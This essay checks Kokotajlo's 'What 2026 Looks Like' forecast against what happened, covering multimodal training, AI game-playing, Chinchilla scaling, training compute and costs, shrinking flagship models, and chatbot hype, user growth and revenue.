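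Wu and colleagues also worked out what the images cost. Their predecessors in the 2025 scaling study had fitted a single loss to text and images combined, so Wu and colleagues measured the text loss separately. They then estimated how much compute a mixed model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. Let r be the number of image tokens per text token, and Γ the amount of text compute that the mixed model needs, as a share of what the text-only model needs. The total, relative to training on text alone, is

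(1 + r) × Γ

If images taught the model nothing about text, Γ would be 1, and adding 30% more tokens as images would take 30% more compute. With r = 0.3, the measured Γ was about 0.9, so total compute rose by about 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). The images therefore helped somewhat with text. They saved about 10% of the text compute but used 27% themselves, so each unit of compute used on images replaced a little over a third of a unit used on text. With r = 0.1, each unit replaced about half a unit. A company that cared only about text would do better to train on more text, as long as more good text was available.

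A large training run may use up the best text, and images would then be worth training on even if they were only a third or half as useful. But that benefit would be much smaller than the leap Kokotajlo described.

The other experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched training runs with and without the image content, to separate the effect of the images from that of the surrounding text. The text loss was almost the same either way, and average scores on 15 text tests were very close. Images brought small gains in coding, common sense and general understanding.

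Two of the experiments used video. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), one model was trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video without captions. The model trained with video did slightly better on a collection of web text, while models trained on mixtures that included captioned images did slightly worse. The mixed models had trained on twice as many tokens and therefore used about twice the compute, so the result shows that video did no harm, but not whether another 520 billion tokens of text would have helped more. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), a finished language model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained further on raw video. It improved by 5.1 points on image tests and 2.9 on video tests. After the usual fine-tuning, it scored below the original model on maths and reasoning in text, as did a version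 fine-tuned without the video training.

The best defence of Kokotajlo's claim is that the effect may appear only in much larger models. The growing advantage in spatial reasoning gives this some support, and the leading companies don't publish comparisons of this kind. But nothing so far suggests that images and video explain much of the progress in language models since GPT-3. The clearest benefit of image input is that models can work with photographs, charts and whatever is on a computer screen.

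### The companion that plays video games

In his forecast for 2026, Kokotajlo imagined an AI companion that would play video games with its user and chat about them. He counts this as a miss. He told Collier that it had seemed easy because researchers already knew how to train AI on games and would only have to add them to the training data. He hadn't considered the cost. Most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process a huge number of visual tokens, and letting ChatGPT play Minecraft with its users wouldn't bring OpenAI much more revenue. Kokotajlo said he should have done some rough arithmetic on the business side.

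The companion looks expensive to run. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 1,536 tokens per picture. At that limit, an hour of play would take about 5.5 million tokens at one picture per second, or 55 million at ten per second, which is still slow for an action game. If a million tokens cost one dollar, the companion would cost between $5.50 and $55 an hour, whereas OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's paid plan at $20 a month. Compressing each picture to 64 tokens, as Flamingo did, would cut the cost by a factor of 24, but the model might then miss small text or a distant enemy.

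Limited ability was less of an obstacle by 2026. In January of that year, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In August it judged that Anthropic's Claude had already done so. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, the newer Claude Fable finished FireRed, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed Pokémon Blue a year earlier, with more help from the software around it.

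Slay the Spire requires more planning. The player fights monsters with a deck of cards and collects better cards along the way. The research organisation Epoch AI had models play it by clicking on the screen. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

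The game is almost ten years old, so the models had probably learned a lot about it from guides and discussions. To check how much this mattered, Epoch also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35% of games, compared with about 95% for top humans. Astra evidently wasn't relying only on what people had written about the first game.

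These results don't solve Kokotajlo's cost problem. Slay the Spire and, for the most part, Pokémon wait for the player to act, so a model can look at one picture, think for a minute and then press a button. A companion in a shooting game would have to react within a fraction of a second while keeping up a conversation.

Google DeepMind came much closer to the forecast in November 2025 with SIMA 2, an agent based on Gemini that plays 3D games from the picture on the screen, takes requests from the user and talks about what it is doing. DeepMind offered it only to a small group of researchers and game developers, and it still had trouble with long tasks. Something like the companion existed before 2026 as a research project, which fits Kokotajlo's explanation that the business case was the weak point.

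### How many people use images and voice

Images and speech now make up a large part of ChatGPT use. In early November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, told Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that users were making 1.5 billion images a week. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an article about the interview on the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports that 250 million people use voice each week.

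With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is a little more than one image per user per week, though a minority of users probably make most of them. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, it reported that 130 million users had made more than 700 million images in a little over a week. The weekly number has therefore more than doubled since, even though those first days included a craze for turning family photos into cartoons.

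About a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 250 million people, use voice. Some of them only dictate messages instead of typing them, which speech recognition programs already made possible in 2022. The number of people who hold spoken conversations with a multimodal model must therefore be smaller.

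## 2023 and 2024: model size, training cost and the largest training run

Kokotajlo predicted that the biggest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion dense parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train. He predicted that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024 and that the year's largest training run would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Language models reached the predicted parameter count in October 2021, two months after the forecast was posted, when Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters. Five months later, DeepMind published a model less than a seventh as large that did better on nearly every test used on both.

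### Chinchilla and the 20-token rule

The largest models of early 2022 were all trained on about the same amount of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion. This fit Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most of any extra compute to add parameters. To check that advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters.

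In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so with a fixed budget a bigger model is trained on less text. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the biggest because they were trained on too little text, so the loss was lowest in between. The best model size grew with compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of text to the power 0.51. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make both the model and its training text about three times as large. Two other methods of analysis gave similar exponents, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for text.

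Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the last steps make only fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and took some readings partway through, before the fine adjustments. This made short runs look worse than they should have, which helped make it seem that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

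DeepMind then tried the new recipe at full scale by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. A group of experienced forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

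Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little text. With the constants A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, these penalties are about 0.05 and 0.22 for Gopher, and 0.09 and 0.14 for Chinchilla. Gopher's penalty for too little text was about four times its penalty for too few parameters, so it made sense to give up some parameters for more text.

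Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gave the field a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The exact number is uncertain because DeepMind had only two large models to compare. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the result, found quite different constants, but its best estimate of 25.6 tokens per parameter is consistent with the rule.

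*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for what the model costs to run afterwards. Companies with many users often train on far more data than the rule recommends. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) points out that Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as were used for Chinchilla, a model of the same size.

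Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work went into a model or how good it is. In 2022 Chinchilla scored above 60% on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do so, a reduction in size by a factor of 18 in two years. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to pass 60% in 2022 had 540 billion parameters, but this overlooks Chinchilla.

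### The forecast's numbers after Chinchilla

Kokotajlo never wrote how many tokens his models would train on, but his other figures imply 17 trillion, or 33 per parameter. This calculation combines his compute figure for 2024 with his parameter figure for 2023, which is reasonable only because he expected no substantially bigger models in between.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
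|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| The forecast's largest model | 500 billion | 17 trillion (implied) | 33 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

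Megatron-Turing NLG matched the forecast only in its parameter count of half a trillion, which turned out to be the measure that mattered least. It used less than a fiftieth of the compute that Kokotajlo had in mind.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is to train a model with about 650 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, which takes 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Kokotajlo's figures are close to both, and he published them seven months before the Chinchilla result.

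He imagined models that learned from images and video as well as text and trained for a whole year, which already required far more data per parameter than GPT-3 had. That is not enough to credit him with anticipating Chinchilla, because he added the compute figure late and there is no sign that he chose it with a number of tokens in mind.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is close to the model he described. It is dense, has four-fifths as many parameters, and used about three-quarters as much compute. However, it could read only text and came out a year later than he expected.

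### What developers disclosed and what Epoch AI inferred

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B's parameter count, number of training tokens and training compute, so anyone can check the compute figure against the other two. OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) released GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-2 without any of these figures. The best available numbers for those three models come from Epoch AI, which estimates the compute used to train leading models and labels each estimate by its precision.

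To estimate GPT-4's training compute, Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the number of chips by how long they ran. It used much the same method for Grok-2, drawing on statements from xAI and Musk. It rates the Grok-2 figure as high-precision and the GPT-4 figure as low-precision. The estimate for Gemini Ultra, also low-precision, combines information about Google's hardware with a guess from the model's test scores. To make such a guess, Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then finds where the new model falls on it. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the largest Llama 3 model at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25.

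Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated training costs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* by adding the electricity bill to the value the hardware lost during training. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year.

| Model and announcement date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final run | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Undisclosed; probably about 1.8 trillion, mixture-of-experts | 2.1 × 10^25 (inferred) | $40 million (inferred) | Two to four months (inferred) |
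| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | Undisclosed | 5.0 × 10^25 (inferred) | $30 million (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 billion, dense (disclosed) | 3.8 × 10^25 (disclosed) | About $60 million at rental prices (inferred) | About 80 days (from disclosed chip-hours) |
| Grok-2, August 2024 | About 270 billion, mixture-of-experts (from files xAI released in 2025) | 3.0 × 10^25 (inferred) | About $40 million at rental prices (inferred) | At least 110 days (inferred) |

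Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the training run cost $40 million, mostly in depreciation, with a little for electricity. At their rate of depreciation, the run would have lasted about two months if the chips were new, and nearly four if they had already lost half their value. A widely repeated leak put the run at 90 to 100 days.

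Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. The run used up to 16,000 chips, so it would have lasted 80 days if all of them ran throughout. For Grok-2, the compute estimate implies about 21 million chip-hours, assuming the chips did useful work at 40% of their top speed. Musk later said that Grok-2 was trained on fewer than 8,000 chips, so the run would have taken at least 110 days. The rental price used for both models is two dollars per chip-hour, roughly the going rate in 2024.

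GPT-4 also appears to be far smaller than the 32 trillion parameters it was rumoured to have. The commonly accepted figure, which OpenAI has never confirmed, is 1.8 trillion, about ten times the size of GPT-3 and an eighteenth of the rumoured size. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 270 billion parameters on each token, as most observers believe, Kokotajlo was right that dense models would grow much more slowly. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, had argued in January 2023 that training costs were bringing dense models close to a practical limit, and that GPT-4 would get past it.

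### Did training take a year and cost hundreds of millions?

None of these four models is known to have trained for close to a year. Kokotajlo overestimated the training time by a factor of about three or four.

The estimates above cover only the final training run, and a company that rented its chips would have paid about twice as much on average. The 2024 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, used rental prices and estimated that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra $191 million. Cottier and colleagues think rental prices exaggerate the cost of leading models, because the developers usually own their hardware or have private deals. Google makes its own chips, which helps explain how Gemini Ultra could have used more compute than GPT-4 but cost less by the estimates above.

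The cost of developing a model also includes experiments, failed attempts and salaries. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final run. For the four models they examined closely, staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. Applied to the $40 million for GPT-4's final run, these ranges give a total of about $70 million to $310 million. Sam Altman was probably counting more than the final run when he said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million.

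Collier credits Kokotajlo with predicting training costs of $100 million or more. That is fair for the cost of the whole project, but Kokotajlo wrote that the models would cost "hundreds of millions of dollars to train", which was probably several times too high for 2023. The full purchase price of the hardware, however, was far higher than he allowed for.

His figures do fit the chips available in 2021. NVIDIA's best chip, the A100, could perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 111 million chip-hours, or 12,700 chips running for a year. At two dollars an hour, this costs about $220 million. NVIDIA's next chip, the H100, reached customers in late 2022 and was about three times as fast. At the H100 speed that Epoch AI uses to convert compute into dollars, the same run takes 35 million chip-hours and costs $70 million. GPT-4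 was still trained on A100s, but it needed less than half as much compute as this run.

Companies also used more chips for less time, probably because a year-long run commits a company to the methods it started with, and a competitor that starts six months later with better methods may finish first.

### Why many flagship models of 2024 were smaller than GPT-4

The parameter counts of the leading models grew more than ten-thousandfold in under five years, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. If the growth trend since GPT-3 had continued, the best models at the end of 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Erdil (2024) instead estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

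Neither company had published a number, so Erdil estimated size from speed and price. A smaller model can write faster on the same chips and costs less to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for the later GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote 100 to 150 tokens per second, about twice as many as GPT-4 Turbo at its fastest. Erdil compared this with calculations of how fast GPT-4 could run at various sizes and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth as large. He warned that the figure could be off by a factor of two. Models with published sizes also suggest that a smaller model could outperform the original GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.3 had 70 billion parameters and Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, had 123 billion, and both did better overall than the original GPT-4.

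Erdil's main explanation is that far more people were using the models than the companies had expected. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing one for a user. Running a model has therefore taken as much compute as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. If GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, as its estimated compute and active parameters imply, that threshold is about 39 trillion tokens. In February 2024 Altman said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. A single model generating all of them would reach 39 trillion in about ten months, not counting the text that users typed in.

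A company in this position can save money by training a smaller model on more text, though how much more is uncertain. Under the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model half the size of Chinchilla would need 1.8 times as much text to match its loss. With the constants from the replication attempt, it would need about six times as much. Either could be worth paying for, because every later request would need only half the compute.

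Companies could also use a large model to train a small one, a method called distillation. In its simplest form, the small model trains on text generated by the large one. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably used distillation to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kokotajlo had written that in 2024 companies would be busy "fine-tuning and distilling" their models, so he was right about the method.

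Developers also made models smaller for a given amount of compute when they switched to the Chinchilla rule, but this was a one-time reduction. Erdil's remaining reasons are that companies had begun training models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, and had begun using other models to generate expensive training data. Both require a huge number of tokens, which a small model can produce more cheaply.

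Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies ran out of chips. The shortage may also explain why they didn't train much larger models, but a shortage of chips and a huge number of users favour small models too, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### Was there "nothing substantially bigger" in 2024?

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists both of Kokotajlo's 2024 claims about scale among the three most impressive predictions for 2022 to 2024. Collier counted the claim about bigger models as a miss. She accepted that there had been some shift towards efficiency, but pointed out that companies had trained some bigger models. Kokotajlo answered "Yep", but she had also just mentioned a wrong prediction about the chip shortage, so his reply is weak evidence against his own forecast.

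The grader also used weak evidence at first, citing a model called V3 as the largest training run of 2024. V3 used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Kokotajlo predicted. A commenter suggested Grok-2 as a better comparison, and the grader agreed. According to Epoch AI's figures, Llama 3.1 405B used more compute than either.

If "bigger" refers to size in parameters, Kokotajlo was right. No model released in 2024 is known to have had more parameters than GPT-4, and several of the best had far fewer. According to BizTechReports (2026), the consultancy Omdia found that the parameter counts of leading models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after increasing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. That finding is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's estimated size unless the 2021 baseline is the largest mixture-of-experts models of that year, but it supports the idea of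 a long plateau.

The evidence on compute is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest models announced in 2024 took just under 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, compared with 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra in 2023. If Gemini Ultra counts as a 2024 model, because the public couldn't use it until February of that year, the largest run grew from 2.1 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This factor of 2.4 is hardly more than the typical error in estimates based on test scores. It also isn't substantial compared with OpenAI's earlier increases, which were about a hundredfold for each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

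The estimate of Gemini Ultra's training compute matches Kokotajlo's 5 × 10^25 FLOP exactly, but this is partly luck, since the true amount could easily be half or double the estimate. But Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is within 25% of his number, and Meta published the figures behind it.

Collier's case is strongest if models are dated by their training rather than their release. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks the training probably ran from May to September 2024, on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, 70,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about four months, six times Kokotajlo's figure. Even the lowest estimates of chips and duration give more than twice his figure. Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower number for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI considers the evidence on chips and duration better than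 the direct evidence on compute.

Grok-3 used even more training compute. Epoch AI lists it as the first model trained with over 10^26 FLOP and puts the total at 4.6 × 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025 but had done most of the training in the last months of 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Musk announced at the start of January 2025 that pretraining had finished and had taken ten times the compute of Grok-2.

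Read literally, Kokotajlo's figure for "the most compute spent on a single training run" was too low for 2024 by a factor of about six to nine, though he was right about the models that people could use by the end of the year. It seems more natural to judge the compute claim by training date, since compute is spent when a model trains, and the claim that "we don't see anything substantially bigger" by release date, since nobody outside the companies could see a model before then. By these standards, the grader was right about model size but too generous about the largest run.

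The compute figure was also less surprising than the grader's ranking suggests. The compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. Extending that trend from GPT-3 would have predicted about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for mid-2024, which is closer to GPT-4.5's compute than Kokotajlo's number was. His slower growth rate better predicted the compute of the best models on the market. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of them used less than three times its compute, because the models with the most compute were not always the best.

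Data on pretraining loss also suggest a slow period. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell only slowly from 2022 until early 2026.

Kokotajlo also predicted that in 2024 companies would spend their money adapting and "playing around with their models, rather than training new or bigger ones". Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion that year on computing for research and training. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost around $400 million at rental prices, and GPT-4o's less than $100 million, so most of the money must have gone on experiments, smaller models and work that never became a product. Kokotajlo was right about where most of the budget would go, but OpenAI still trained a model much bigger than GPT-4 with less than a tenth of it.

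## 2023 and 2024: chatbot hype, revenue and the slowdown that was expected

OpenAI could spend billions of dollars on experiments in 2024 because investors expected chatbots to earn far more later. Kokotajlo predicted this excitement, but in his story the "insane" hype of 2023 begins to fade in 2024. By then, other people are put off by the stereotype of the typical user as a lonely basement-dweller who thinks his chatbot is conscious.

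### Four ways to measure hype

Hype means expectations that exceed what a technology can do, and no single number measures it. Venture funding is probably the closest measure, since investors back their expectations with money. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) was $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Startup funding as a whole fell by more than a third that year, so the increase wasn't just part of a general boom. In 2024, generative AI investment rose to $33.9 billion, about 19% above the AI Index's revised figure for 2023. Growth had slowed a lot, but investment was still higher than at the supposed peak. A few huge deals dominate these totals, so they are a poor guide to the mood among ordinary startups.

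According to the AI Index, 266 of the 500 largest US companies mentioned AI on their calls with investors in 2022, and 394 did in 2023. FactSet, a financial data company, counted 179 companies in the S&P 500 that mentioned it on their calls about the last quarter of 2023, and 241 a year later. These counts include complaints about the cost of AI as well as promises of a revolution, so they measure how widely AI was discussed rather than how optimistic companies were about it. The press was just as keen to talk about AI, and Collins Dictionary made "AI" its word of the year for 2023. The tone changed in 2024, and in August The Economist ran an article headlined "Artificial intelligence is losing hype".

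According to the analytics company Similarweb, monthly visits to ChatGPT's website reached about 1.8 billion in May 2023, then fell for three months in a row, to 1.43 billion in August. These figures exclude people who use a phone app. Some commentators blamed the school holidays for the fall, and others thought the novelty had worn off. The site didn't clearly beat its May 2023 record until May 2024, but by October 2024 it had 3.7 billion visits a month.

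The last measure, user growth, tracks adoption. It is relevant because Kokotajlo gave a captured user base as one of his reasons for the fading hype.

Judged by funding and mentions, 2023 deserves the word "insane" at least as much as any earlier year did. Both measures kept rising in 2024.

### Did most of the apps fail to work?

Kokotajlo expected most of the startups' new apps to fail, but wrote that some would work, which would be enough to motivate the rest. GitHub Copilot, which had 1.3 million paying subscribers by early 2024, fits his prediction that some would work.

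The best evidence on the others comes from the venture capital firm Sequoia, which looked in September 2023 at how often people returned to generative AI apps. On a given day, the best consumer apps were used by 60% to 65% of their monthly users. The median for generative AI apps was 14%. People may stop using an app that works well because they rarely need it, so this supports Kokotajlo's claim only indirectly. Sequoia noted that companion apps such as Character.AI were an exception. Kokotajlo had expected chatbots that are fun to talk to, and in 2023 these were among the few new products that people came back to daily.

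Even so, companion chatbots were hard to build a company on. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 for a friendly personal chatbot called Pi, and nine months later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Google hired back Character.AI's founders in August 2024. Assistants sold as gadgets fared worse. In April 2024 Humane began selling a $699 voice-controlled AI pin worn on clothing, which reviewers found slow and unreliable. The forecast's "hype begins to fade" would look quite good if it had been about startups selling companions and assistants.

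### ChatGPT's users from November 2023 to December 2024

OpenAI reports ChatGPT's weekly active users, the number of people who use it at least once in a week, and it gave four round numbers during this period. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Hits 300 Million Users* includes the first, from November 2023. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) recorded the second in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, and PYMNTS (2024) gives the other two.

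| Date | Weekly active users | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | 100 million | |
| 29 August 2024 | 200 million | 10 million |
| 28 October 2024 | 250 million | 25 million |
| 4 December 2024 | 300 million | About 40 million |

The gains in the last column are rough, because companies like to announce milestones and the exact date on which ChatGPT passed each one is unknown. The start of the school year probably also helped in the autumn. But growth clearly sped up during 2024, in both percentage and absolute terms. Monthly growth rose from about 7% before the end of August to about 13% afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users by February 2025.

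The preceding months look much more like Kokotajlo's story. OpenAI's services had around 100 million monthly users in March 2024, according to leaked OpenAI documents that Willison (2024) quotes from a news report. Outside analysts had estimated the same number for January 2023, and OpenAI had claimed 100 million *weekly* users in November 2023. Anyone who uses a product in a given week also counts as a user for that month, so either ChatGPT had stopped growing over the winter or the counts used different definitions. The flat web traffic suggests that much of the slowdown was real.

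By June 2024 the monthly figure had jumped to 350 million. In April OpenAI had begun letting people use ChatGPT without an account, and in May it had given free users GPT-4o, a much better model than the one they had been using. Some of the jump may come from counting visitors without accounts, but the weekly figures and web traffic also rose sharply that year.

Growth therefore stalled roughly from the summer of 2023 to the spring of 2024, then picked up just when it was forecast to slow down. Surveys from spring 2024 suggested that chatbots still had many potential users to reach, although a forecaster looking at the data that March could easily have concluded that they had already reached most of them. In a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford, only 7% of Americans, 2% of Britons and 1% of Japanese used ChatGPT daily, and many people had never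 heard of it.

Business use grew as well. In August 2024 OpenAI said that use of its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models, had doubled since it released the cheap GPT-4o mini. Willison asked whether that meant in the previous five weeks, and an OpenAI product head confirmed that it did. Lower prices and a better free version brought in people who hadn't found chatbots worth the trouble before. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024 doesn't include this effect, because the companies in it sell to a fixed group of enthusiasts.

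### The doubts of mid-2024

Investors began to have doubts at about the time Kokotajlo expected. In June 2024, Goldman Sachs published a collection of interviews and analysis titled "Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?" Technology companies were about to spend around a trillion dollars on AI over the following years, and Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that earlier technologies such as the internet had from the start been cheaper than what they replaced, whereas AI was an expensive way to do low-paid work. Some of his colleagues disagreed in the same publication, but people mostly shared only its title.

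A few days earlier, David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, had published "AI's $600B Question". His calculation starts from the $150 billion a year that he expected NVIDIA to be earning from data centre chips by the end of 2024. Chips make up about half the cost of running a data centre, the rest being energy, buildings and so on, so he doubled the number. The companies that rent the computing power need a profit margin too, which he set at 50%, so he doubled it again:

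$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

This is how much customers would have to spend on AI each year to justify the chips. Cahn assumed generous AI revenue for the big technology companies and still found a gap of about $500 billion. When he did the same calculation in September 2023, the gap was $125 billion.

Cahn's question was a good one, and revenue still fell well short two years later. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. But Cahn's calculation compares chips bought today with revenue earned today, although the chips will run for years. A fast-growing industry will always look bad on this test, and so will one that is about to collapse.

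Gartner, a consultancy, publishes a yearly "hype cycle", a curve on which new technologies climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover. It placed generative AI at the peak in August 2023 and just past it a year later. This matches the forecast almost perfectly, but it isn't strong evidence, because Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement on a curve where disappointment always follows excitement. The Economist estimated in its August article that only about a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle.

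Share prices briefly reflected the doubts. NVIDIA's stock fell by more than a quarter between mid-June and early August 2024, but it had recovered nearly all of that loss by the end of the year. In October, investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion.

The leaked documents Willison quotes also show that OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, when market sentiment was lowest, was more than three times that of a year earlier. The market's doubts were about whether AI would ever earn enough to justify the spending, and had little to do with people losing interest in chatbots.

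*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* lists the fading hype and the captured user base among the predictions that seemed "most off". A commenter replied that the passage was "completely on the money". The disagreement makes sense if the commenter was thinking of the mood among investors and journalists in the summer of 2024, and the grader was thinking of user numbers. But Kokotajlo predicted that growth would slow because most potential users already had a chatbot, and that was wrong by a wide margin. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled in 13 months and kept growing. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread.

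His mistake probably came from expecting people to use chatbots mainly for fun. Only a limited number of people may well enjoy that, but far more have emails to write or homework to finish.

### Did revenue repay the cost of training?

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* also ranks the prediction that revenue would repay training costs within about a year among the three most impressive, and Collier counts it as fulfilled. The forecast's fifth footnote cites an estimate by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, that GPT-3 was earning $120 million a year, about 20 times its training cost. Kokotajlo reasoned that bigger and better models could therefore cost much more and still pay for themselves.

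Public figures could lead to an estimate like Gwern's. In March 2021, OpenAI announced that GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day, or about 6 billion tokens. At the list price of six cents per thousand tokens for the largest model, that would be $360,000 a day, or $131 million a year. But many customers used smaller and cheaper versions, and some probably paid less than the list price or nothing. You and Bye report that OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was only $28 million, including the first month of ChatGPT, and conclude that GPT-3 never earned more than tens of millions a year. Gwern's estimate was at least four times too high, unless revenue fell steeply between 2021 and 2022.

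Kokotajlo's argument holds despite this error because he had left a large margin. Fortune (2024) cites an estimate of $4.6 million for the cost of training GPT-3, and even $28 million is about six times that.

OpenAI's revenue then grew much faster than its training costs. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) at $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News. The 2023 figure equals the $2 billion that Kokotajlo had found for the entire world chatbot market in 2021.

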